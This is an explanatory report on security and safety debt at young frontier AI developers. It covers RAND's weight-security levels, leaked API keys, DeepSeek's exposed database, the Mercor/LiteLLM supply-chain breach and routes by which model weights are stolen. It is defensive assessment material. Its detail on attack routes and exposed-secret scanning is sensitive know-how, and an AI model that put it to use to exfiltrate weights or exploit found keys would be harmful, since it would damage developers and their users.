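# Security and safety debt in new frontier AI developers

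## What security and safety debt is, and which companies count as new

A company has security debt when it puts off protecting itself against intruders, thieves and leaks and must do that work later, at higher cost or risk. It has safety debt when it puts off testing AI models for dangerous abilities, limiting harmful use, handling incidents or hiring people for these tasks. Any software firm can run up security debt. Both debts have become a concern at the small group of companies that build the most capable AI models, because several of them are very young. Mistral, a French developer, went from founding to a model near the top of the field in under a year. The American company xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek each took less than two. Customers, investors and regulators now have to judge, mostly from outside, whether security and safety work at these companies kept pace with their models.

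### Weights, frontier models and safety frameworks

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs, and when training ends they are, in effect, the product. Inkling, a model that the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). At two bytes each, they take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission and can alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

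Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights for download, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Reflection AI, a New York company, did the same with Beam, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. Developers that instead sell access to their models keep the weights on servers they control, and theft of those weights is a serious loss to them. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

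A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The definition is vague, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says only "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, because it can be counted. A rule of thumb puts Inkling's training compute at about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, multiplying the 41 billion parameters active at any one time by the 45 trillion tokens (fragments of text, image or sound) in the initial training data, then by six operations for each pairing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reserves some duties for a "large frontier developer", which must exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

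Bengio and colleagues define a secure system as one that resists technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks, and a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. The theft of a model's weights is a security failure that also makes the model less safe, because none of the filters and monitors on the developer's own servers apply to the stolen copy.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Most of it consists of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security around the weights and add safeguards before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the independent model evaluator METR, found such policies at twelve companies. Most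 of the twelve also set conditions for halting a model's release or development.

### From technical debt to security debt

This use of "debt" comes from programming. In the early 1990s Ward Cunningham's team was building WyCash+, a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities, by shipping a working version and rewriting it as they learned. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) defends this practice by comparing shipping first-time code to borrowing, which speeds up development as long as the team soon repays the debt with a rewrite. Cunningham compared working out the whole program before writing any of it to paying in full up front. But he also warned, "Every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt," and said that enough debt can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill.

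Later writers applied the idea to security. In *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021), the principal is the gap between the ideal decision and the actual one, and the interest is the extra effort of closing that gap later. *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain Based Systems* (2019) includes legal and reputational damage as possible forms of interest. It also notes that a company can take on debt unintentionally, and that unnoticed debt can grow into a significant risk.

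An invented example shows the two parts. A start-up has ten systems from which an intruder could reach its model weights, and securing each one takes three engineer-days, so the principal is 30 engineer-days. The company puts the work off for a year and grows steadily to 60 such systems, which raises the principal to 180 engineer-days. Suppose each unsecured system has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of letting a thief through. The monthly risk of theft then rises from about 1% to about 6%, and the chance of at least one theft during the year is roughly one in three. Over the same year, the value of the weights rises from $2 million to $200 million. The expected loss climbs from $20,000 a month to nearly $12 million a month, mostly because the weights are worth more.

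Securing every system as it arrived would also have taken 180 engineer-days, so the company saved no work by waiting and ran a one-in-three risk of an incident in the meantime. Two times out of three, no incident occurs and the managers conclude that they chose well. A clean incident record is therefore weak evidence that a young company has no debt. Doing the security work later also cannot undo a theft, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

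The comparison with a loan has limits. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) gives a research definition that confines technical debt to a system's internal qualities, mainly how easily programmers can maintain and extend it. Under that definition, debt hurts only if someone plans to change the system, but security debt hurts even if nobody does, because attackers choose when to attack. In *Technical Debt*, the programmer Martin Fowler warns that borrowing to go faster stops helping within weeks, much sooner than the word "loan" suggests. He also asks whether a team took on its debt deliberately, and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. Both questions help in judging a developer, because a company that can list what it has postponed, and why, is in a better position than one that cannot.

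Security debt is also very common. Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, counts any known flaw that stays open for more than a year as security debt. By that measure, Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) reports that 82% of organisations have some debt and 60% have flaws that are both severe and highly exploitable. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), a summary by Veracode's research partner, adds that the figures come from scans of 1.6 million applications and that the share with debt was 74% a year earlier. As a vendor, Veracode has reasons to publish alarming numbers, but even if the true rate were half as high, we would learn little from finding some debt at a new AI company. It is more useful to ask how much there is, what it exposes and whether it is shrinking.

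### Why fast growth might create debt

The argument that young AI companies carry more debt than others starts with arithmetic. Each new engineer needs accounts, and each new system needs secrets, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give a person or program access. Somebody has to decide who may reach what. With 50 employees and 20 systems there are 1,000 such decisions; with 200 employees and 80 systems there are 16,000. Headcount and systems each grew fourfold and the work of control grew sixteenfold, so a security team that merely keeps pace with headcount falls behind. (Grouping employees by role cuts the number a great deal, but setting up the roles is exactly the sort of job that a busy start-up postpones.)

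Another factor is the value of what the company holds. Weights are worth little early in a training run and a great deal at the end, while recruiting a security team takes months. A company can also have money and contracts before it has valuable weights. Reflection's founders started the company in March 2024 and unveiled Beam, its first model, in October 2026. By then, it had a $25 billion valuation, agreements to supply the US Departments of Energy and War, and a $6.3 billion deal for computing power, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). A foreign intelligence service had reason to take an interest months before any customer could download a model. Reflection therefore needed security early, though these facts don't show how good its security was.

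*Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, traces much debt to the tension between good engineering practice and other pressures, including the pressure to ship. An AI developer can't run its final safety tests until the model is nearly finished, so they come at the end of the schedule. If training overruns by three weeks and the launch date stays the same, the company has three fewer weeks for testing. Moving the date is harder for a company that needs its first release to justify its valuation than for one that already sells a dozen products.

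This argument rests on reasoning about how companies grow, and data on ordinary software support it only loosely. Cyentia reports that organisations keep getting better at detecting flaws but have hardly improved their capacity to fix them, which fits the idea that protective work lags. But this finding applies to organisations in general, including old ones.

There is a decent case that new companies carry less debt than older ones. A new company has no twenty-year-old servers, no forgotten accounts from an acquisition and no customers who depend on an insecure feature. It can require hardware keys from the first employee and keep the weights in one place that five people can access, which is far easier than taking access away from five thousand. The first published safety framework also came from a young company. METR dates Anthropic's framework to September 2023, when the company was under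 three years old, and OpenAI, which is five years older, followed that December.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in June 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, took this approach further than anyone. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, says the company has one goal and one product, avoids frequent releases, and aims to advance safety and capability together. That plan removes most of the pressure from launch dates, but it doesn't make what the company holds any less valuable. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the plan because the company published no research in its first two years.

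A new company also doesn't start entirely free of security debt. Cyentia found that most critical security debt is in open-source and other third-party components, which a new company installs in its first week. My guess is that starting fresh is a real advantage for access control and a small one for software supply, but the advantage lasts only if someone uses it before hiring begins.

### Which companies are new

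A developer counts as a new entrant if it was founded, or started building frontier models, within about the last five years. An established developer has built them for longer, whatever its size. Founding years are easy to look up, but deciding which model was a developer's first at frontier scale is a matter of judgement. The table uses the developer's first general-purpose model that was close to the best at the time.

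| Developer | Founded | First frontier-scale model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | 2026 (Inkling) | New |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | 2026 (Beam) | New |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | None shown by late August 2026 | New |
| xAI | 2023 | 2024 (Grok-2) | New |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) | New |
| Mistral | 2023 | 2024 (Mistral Large) | New |
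| Anthropic | 2021 | 2023 (Claude) | Established, narrowly |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2020 (GPT-3) | Established |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 (merged with Google Brain in 2023) | 2021 (Gopher) | Established |
| Meta | 2004 | 2023 (Llama) | Mixed |

Several entries in the table are disputable. Thinking Machines writes that Inkling is not the strongest model available, and in Reflection's own tests, Beam matched a Chinese open model from July that already had a successor. Both models are near the frontier at best. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion without showing a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), so it belongs in the table for its resources and aims.

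Which companies count as "new" depends heavily on the cut-off. If the limit is three years since founding, only Thinking Machines, Reflection and Safe Superintelligence qualify. A five-year limit adds xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A six-year limit adds Anthropic, which puts both the highest and the lowest scorers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in the new group. Counting from the first frontier-scale release makes almost every company new except OpenAI. Any claim about "new developers" that reverses when the limit moves by a year is really a claim about Anthropic. It is fairer to compare companies at the same age, such as xAI in 2026 and Anthropic in 2024, though the models of 2026 are more dangerous and need more protection.

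Meta is a mixed case because it is an old company whose frontier work is recent. In 2025 it also gathered that work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A new team inside an old company inherits a security department, an incident response team and lawyers, but not people who know how to test whether a model can help someone make bioweapons. Such a team would probably start with little security debt and a good deal of safety debt, so the two need separate assessments.

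### Other explanations for a lag

Suppose that new entrants do turn out to be behind on some measure. Age may not be the reason. Ten companies are too few to separate the possible causes by statistics, so a judge has to hold each observed lag against the alternatives:

- Size. A company of 200 has fewer people for every task, at any age. If size is the cause, a small old developer should lag as well, and a new one should catch up as it hires.
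- Leadership priorities. Some founders care more about severe risks than others do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk, and more years in business would not by themselves change that.
- Open-weight strategy. A developer that plans to publish its weights has less reason to guard them, although it still has to protect them before release, along with its customers' data. DeepSeek, Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines all publish weights, so among these ten companies openness and youth largely go together. Reflection argues that openness makes systems safer, because more researchers can find the flaws.
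- Home country. Laws and customs of disclosure differ. The Institute attributes DeepSeek's rating largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. Yet its three failing grades went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, which counts against country as the whole story.
- Unequal disclosure. A company that says little can look worse than it is, or better. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered the Institute's survey; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Part of any gap between those groups may therefore measure willingness to fill in a form, and only evidence that does not depend on the company's cooperation, such as a database left open to the internet, can get around the problem.

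## How to check everyday security: exposed keys, databases and suppliers

An outsider can check a fair amount of a company's everyday security without asking it anything, because the most common mistakes leave traces on the public internet. It makes sense to do these checks before those that need documents or interviews.

| Check | Where to look | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Public code and its history | Code the company has published, including old versions and copies | A working key that opens models, training data or customer records |
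| Databases and file stores | Every internet address under the company's domain names | Private records that anyone can read without a password |
| Staff accounts | Employees' own public code, and how the company issues and cancels keys | A key that works for days after a warning, or opens far more than its holder needs |
| Suppliers | Outside software, and contractors who hold the company's data | The company can't list them, or can't quickly replace the keys a thief took through them |

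None of this is specific to AI, and a company could fail every check and still guard its model weights well. But these protections are easy to put in place, and a company that hasn't done so may not have finished the harder ones either. An assessor who finds an exposed key or database should report it and go no further, since using someone else's key can be a crime even if the owner left it publicly visible.

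### Public code and its history

Most AI companies keep some code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Programs need secret keys to reach other services, and a programmer in a hurry will often paste one straight into a file. If that file goes into a public repository (a project folder open to everyone), anyone can copy the key. Deleting the line afterwards doesn't help much, because GitHub keeps the earlier versions. The key may also remain in a fork, a copy of the project under another account, or in a gist, a code snippet posted separately. It works until the company revokes it, meaning that the company's servers stop accepting it.

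In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz ran this check on the Forbes AI 50, a magazine's list of promising private AI companies that ranges from Anthropic to smaller firms such as Glean and Crusoe. Wiz's *Exposure Report* explains that GitHub, the companies and security vendors looking for customers already run ordinary scans, so Wiz searched where those scans don't reach. Its researchers went through the full history of each project and its forks, including deleted forks, along with gists and the logs from automated build jobs. They also looked for key formats from newer AI services, which older scanners often miss.

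The researchers then searched employees' own public repositories. They started with the people each company publicly lists as members on GitHub, and added followers, code contributors and accounts with the company's name in their profile. They also matched names against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and npm, a registry of JavaScript software. Finally, they confirmed, partly by hand, which of these people worked for the company.

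Wiz found that 65% of the companies had leaked verified secrets. "Verified" normally means that a scanner tested the secret and it worked. In the most serious case Wiz describes, at a company that did not agree to be named, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 of the company's private models, and employees' keys exposed the training data for many private models. At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, some of the leaked keys could be used to manage the company's account and list its members. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, had left a key to its own service in a plain-text settings file.

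The size of a company's GitHub presence did not determine whether it leaked secrets. The smallest company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, so its secrets must have been found outside its official code. The largest company without a leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz thinks that company probably manages its secrets well, and takes this as a sign that leaks are preventable.

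That may be right, but luck would also explain it. Suppose each programmer has a 2% chance per year of publishing a working key. Over two years, a firm with 14 programmers has a 43% chance of at least one leak, a firm with 28 has a 68% chance, and a firm with 200 is almost certain to have one. A firm of 28 with ordinary habits would have no leaks about one time in three. Whether it has ever leaked a key is a poor question to ask a large developer, because the answer is almost certainly yes.

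Wiz also warned the companies, but almost half of its disclosures failed to reach anyone or got no response. Wiz does not say how many companies responded. LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly. Many others had no official channel for such reports, which is a worse sign than the leak itself because a working inbox costs almost nothing.

### How much the 65% proves

News reports differ on what the 65% is a share of. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* applies it to all 50 firms, while SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* applies it to those with a GitHub footprint. SecurityWeek is right, because Wiz's findings cover the list "minus the few without a GitHub presence", although Wiz's opening paragraph is loosely worded. The figure also can't be a share of all 50, since 32 companies would be 64% and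 33 would be 66%. If "few" means no more than four, the possible counts are 30 of 46, 31 of 48 or 32 of 49.

A bigger problem is that Wiz did not scan a comparison group of older firms. The nearest substitute is its figure for organisations in general. According to Wiz's *Secrets Found. Owners Identified. Issues Fixed*, 61% of organisations have public repositories that contain cloud keys or access tokens. That figure comes from Wiz's *2025 State of Code Security*, which uses data that the company's products collected from hundreds of thousands of repositories during 2024.

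The two methods differ too much for a proper comparison, but the AI companies hardly stand out. Wiz searched them harder than usual, yet its figure was only four points higher. With fewer than 50 companies, chance alone could move that figure by about 13 points either way.

The Forbes list is also a poor sample of new frontier developers. Sequoia Capital's *AI 50* (2025) plays down the big model makers in that year's edition and stresses companies whose products carry out office work. The list includes older companies too. Upstox's *Top 10 AI startups from Forbes AI 50 List* (2025) gives founding years from 2013, for the data company Databricks, to 2023, for xAI. Wiz did not break down its results by company age, so they don't show whether the younger companies leaked more.

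Wiz also has a commercial interest in finding leaks. It sells a secret scanner, and its first recommendation is to deploy secret scanning. It began from the hypothesis that any AI company with a big enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets". These are reasons to distrust the framing more than the findings. Companies acknowledged and fixed a good number of the leaks, so there is little doubt that those were real.

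Leaked keys are an old and general problem. The academic study *How Bad Can It Git* examined billions of GitHub files and attributed frequent accidental leaks to common development practices. The secret-scanning company GitGuardian detected 29 million secrets on public GitHub in 2025, a third more than the year before, according to daily.dev's summary, *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks* (2026). What a leaked key gave access to and how long it worked matter more than the leak itself.

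### Databases open to the internet

For the second check, an assessor lists every address under a company's domain name and sees which ones respond and whether they ask for a password. Wiz did this to DeepSeek in January 2025, just after a new reasoning model had made the company famous. Wiz found about 30 addresses, most of which were harmless, such as the chatbot and a status page. It then tried ports (numbered entrances to a server) other than the two that normal web traffic uses. It found two more open, and both led to a database with no password.

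Wiz found DeepSeek's exposed database within minutes. Anyone with a web browser could run commands on it, and one of its tables held more than a million log entries. These included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor had full control of the database and might also have been able to copy files from the server, depending on the database's settings. Wiz reports that it ran no intrusive commands beyond listing what was there.

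DeepSeek secured its exposed database quickly, but it evidently had no clear channel for outsiders to report the problem. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters that DeepSeek took the database down "in less than an hour" (Satter, *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*). Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* says it took half an hour from when Wiz made contact. It also reports that Wiz didn't know whom to contact, so it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, and never got a reply.

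Reuters' *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says* reports that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store by the Monday of that week. The logs start three weeks earlier, on 6 January, so DeepSeek did not set up the logging system in a hurry that weekend to handle the rush of new users. The start date doesn't show when the database became reachable from outside, or who else got in. Luttwak thought the database was so easy to find that others probably had found it.

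### Staff accounts

A company can lose control of its systems through any employee's account or key. xAI had two such leaks in 2025. In the first, an employee published a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, as the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported. Some were unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and others appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Elon Musk's other companies. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who publicised the leak, saw no sign that the key gave access to user data.

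The delay was the worst part. GitGuardian's automatic system alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian wrote directly to xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to file its report through xAI's programme for outside researchers, and the repository was gone within hours. xAI could act quickly once the right people knew, but for 59 days the only warning had gone to the employee who made the mistake.

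The second leak came in July, about ten weeks after the first became public. An employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), who had previously worked for several of Musk's companies, published a script containing an xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that it opened at least 52 models, including one created four days before the leak. The employee's repository came down after Caturegli emailed him, but the key still worked when the story ran. Taking down the file had done nothing about copies that others might already have made. (The July story describes the person behind the first leak as a DOGE employee too, whereas the original report has him on xAI's technical staff.)

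In both cases, the leaked key also gave access to too many models. Few people need 50 or 60 models for their daily work, and either leak would have been minor if the key had opened only two. An assessor can ask a company to show what a typical engineer's key can open, when it expires, and who is alerted if it appears in public. Staff should also need a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, to log in. Wiz recommends setting rules for new employees' GitHub accounts, including keeping personal projects in personal accounts.

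xAI is hardly alone in being slow to revoke. In GitGuardian's data, as summarised by daily.dev, 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 were still unrevoked in 2026.

### Suppliers

A developer can do all of this well and still lose data through a supplier. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and investors valued it at $10 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In March 2026, intruders got into its systems through LiteLLM, free software that connects programs to AI services.

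LiteLLM's developers believe the attack probably started with Trivy, a security scanner they used. Attackers took over a LiteLLM maintainer's account and, on 24 March, uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that this bypassed the project's official release process. Both versions stole passwords and keys from any system that installed them.

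The poisoned versions were up for only a few hours, but stolen keys keep working after the malicious software is gone. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the people affected, reports that the intruder was in the company's systems from 24 to 30 March. A company that waits a few days before installing new versions would have avoided this attack, though waiting also delays urgent fixes. The other defence is to replace every key as soon as news of such an attack breaks, which requires knowing where they all are.

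What the thieves took is still partly in dispute. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed four terabytes, including source code, but nobody has confirmed that figure. Mercor (2026) describes the harm to customers as "very limited" and says that only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. Both can be true, since 40,000 is under 1% of five million. Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April and sent the letters about their own data on 25 June, twelve weeks after the intrusion ended.

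Mercor also wrote in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Meta had suspended its projects by then, and Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship. Outsiders who got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April reportedly used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

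Afterwards Mercor audited all its third-party software, began replacing its keys regularly, tightened its network rules, and brought in round-the-clock monitoring and outside testers. It had some protections before, and these improvements don't prove that every measure was missing. But a $10 billion company with such customers should already have had these measures in place, and a customer could have asked about each one before signing.

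The episode involved more than a young company's failure. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) counts more than 2,500 affected organisations across many industries. Some of the most established developers also had secrets at stake because they had all chosen the same three-year-old supplier.

### Age, growth or neither

Anthropic, which only just counts as established, made the same basic mistake twice within a week. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. They included a draft announcement of the model later released as Mythos. The system that ran Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, which staff had apparently forgotten to do. Anthropic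 closed access after *Fortune* contacted it that day. It blamed human error and said that the files did not involve customer data or its core systems.

Five days later the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reports that the latest release contained a 60-megabyte debugging file from which anyone could read the original code, about 512,000 lines of it. Copies spread within hours. Anthropic told Nolan, for *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026), that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". An outside researcher suspected that someone had bypassed the release checks, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, its checks ran normally and missed the file, which is not much more reassuring. An early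 version of the same tool had exposed its code in February 2025.

Neither leak included model weights or, by Anthropic's account, customer data, so both were less serious than DeepSeek's open database. But the errors were just as elementary, and much older companies make them too. Nolan points out that Apple, founded in 1976, shipped a redesigned App Store website in late 2025 with its debugging files left on, which let anyone with a browser read the site's code. Google has accidentally put internal documents at public addresses.

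Age alone therefore explains little. It can't even explain the differences among the young companies: DeepSeek and xAI both date from 2023, and one closed its hole within an hour of a warning while the other left a key working for two months. (Wiz had written to everyone it could find at DeepSeek, whereas GitGuardian's first alert went to a single xAI employee, so even this comparison is a bit unfair to xAI.)

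Rapid growth is a more plausible explanation than a company's age. GitHub's *Understanding your organization's exposure to secret leaks* says the risk rises with many developers who need credentials, rapid releases and reliance on manual checks. Fast-growing companies tend to have all three, whatever their age. At the time of their incidents, DeepSeek had the most downloaded app in the App Store, Mercor had raised $350 million the previous October, and Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $19 billion a year.

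But fast-growing companies also attract people who look for security flaws. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it was in the news, while an unknown start-up can leave a database open for years without anyone reporting it. The known cases would therefore look much the same even if growth had no effect on errors. On present evidence, these mistakes don't correlate with a company's age, and the link with growth is plausible but unproven.

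A better study would run Wiz's scan on both young and old companies, and record how fast each was growing and how long each took to revoke a leaked key. It would need many more companies than the AI 50, because distinguishing a leak rate of 65% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 170 companies in each group. An assessor of frontier developers therefore has to check each one individually.

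## How to judge whether model weights are protected

An assessor has to ask the company how many copies of a model's weights exist and who could steal one, because a scan can find an exposed database within minutes but can't answer those questions. The assessor also has to know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### How weights leave a company

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, AI companies and the security industry. It lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from a guessed password to an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them in the real world. For a young company, most of the realistic ones involve one of four groups:

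- Insiders already have access. An employee who works with the weights every day can copy them for money, under threat or out of a grievance. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed to a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.
- Outsiders with a stolen account can do whatever its owner could. The leaked token that opened about 1,000 private models at one AI company gave this kind of access.
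- Partners sometimes receive a copy for good reasons, such as research or running the model on their own machines. The weights are then only as safe as the partner keeps them.
- Suppliers write software that runs inside the company's systems, or hold some of its data. The Mercor breach began with a supplier's software.

Strong protection against one group doesn't make up for weak protection against another. If a company posts guards at its data centre but forgets a copy on a researcher's laptop, a thief will go for the laptop. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at some AI labs still kept weights on their laptops. The first things to ask for are therefore lists of every copy and of everyone who can read one.

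### RAND's five security levels

RAND spelled out the attacker's team, time and budget for each of its five levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report, reprints the figures.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access limits and logs for sensitive files, a second proof of identity at login, regular software updates |
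| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption in storage and transit, hardware keys, a record of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with far less money | Few central copies, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, constant test attacks |
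| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, state support | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep weights encrypted during use |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

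Each level includes the controls from the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The dollar figures are the attacker's budget, and RAND did not estimate the cost of defence.

RAND says its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims SL3 is reporting its own judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed a great deal about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

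Showing that a company falls short of a security level is easier than showing that it meets one. A company doesn't meet SL2 if even one copy of the weights is on a laptop, and it doesn't meet SL3 if an engineer can export the weights without anyone else's approval.

One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the hardware. A two-terabyte model, about the size of Inkling, takes under four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, copying takes about six months, which gives the security team plenty of time to notice. The limit also applies to the model's answers. Text takes up little space, but a popular chatbot sends out far more than a megabit every second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it would interfere with legitimate use without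 stopping theft.

### What the levels cost in time and money

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote about protecting research ideas, which leak more easily than weights, and still judged that most organisations could quickly put the two lowest levels in place. They expect staff to notice the constraints from level 3 onwards, and think levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole company operates.

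In 2024, RAND considered SL5, the top of the scale, not yet possible. SecurityWeek, summarising RAND's report, wrote that the necessary measures would take five years to put in place, which would mean 2029. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI labs, government and data-centre companies, is working towards a similar date. Thiergart, who co-leads it, spoke in May 2025 of giving American labs the option of SL5 within three years. The group's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims for labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

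The draft focuses on what a company can't rush, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting. Chip makers need years to add a security feature, so a developer that asks late has to use the chips already on the market. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on the host computer's main processor to keep other software out of their memory. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

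*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives a much shorter estimate of about twelve months to move from SL3 to SL5. But that scenario assumes that the government treats the work as a top priority and that AI systems have superhuman security skills.

The cost estimates are vaguer. The American think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, in which the full-scale data centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, after two to three years of coordination between agencies. None of these works gives a cost for SL3 or SL4, the levels for which a new developer would most need a figure.

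### Why the middle levels are hard for a small company

A small company can buy much of what SL1 requires. Large cloud providers already guard their buildings and sell sound login and monitoring tools, and RAND advises companies at that stage to use such products rather than write their own. From SL3 on, the company needs people and habits that it can't buy ready-made.

Many of these costs are no lower for a small company. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one qualified person on watch at all times takes at least five employees once holidays and illness are included. That is 8% of the staff at a company of 60 and 0.1% at a company of 5,000. The small company can hire an outside monitoring firm, but that gives another supplier access to its systems. SL3 also calls for elite outside teams to attack the company's defences and for security staff who have dealt with state-backed hackers, but few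 such people exist and every developer wants them.

Requiring a second person's approval is difficult in a small team. In a research team of 20, the engineer who approves an export of the weights may also run the training cluster and maintain the logs. The approver also works closely with the person making the request and has the same deadline. Even with the rule in place, one determined person could still get round it.

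A small company has the advantage, though, of giving fewer people access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, and a start-up with 25 employees is already that small. Dean assumed that around 1,000 people at a leading developer worked with the weights, and expected this to keep companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2. He also assumed that about 0.5% of staff with access to a leading American developer's secrets were leaking them to a rival state, roughly the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 20 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly includes one. Dean's figures are guesses, but they show how much security a growing company loses if it gives every new researcher access by default.

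Incentives also matter. IFP's proposal points out that a developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, but pays the full cost of prevention and falls behind rivals that skip it. This applies to developers of any size, but it probably most affects those that have not yet sold anything.

### Three leaks: NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

NovelAI, a small American company, sells AI-generated stories and images. In October 2022, days after it launched its image generator, an intruder got into its GitHub account and other code stores. The image models' weights and the company's source code soon circulated on file-sharing networks. NovelAI had built the models by further training Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the leaked weights exposed only its own improvements. The company announced the breach within days and kept the service running, but the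 weights stayed in circulation and hobbyists built new models from them. The leak shows why weights shouldn't be accessible from the accounts programmers use for code.

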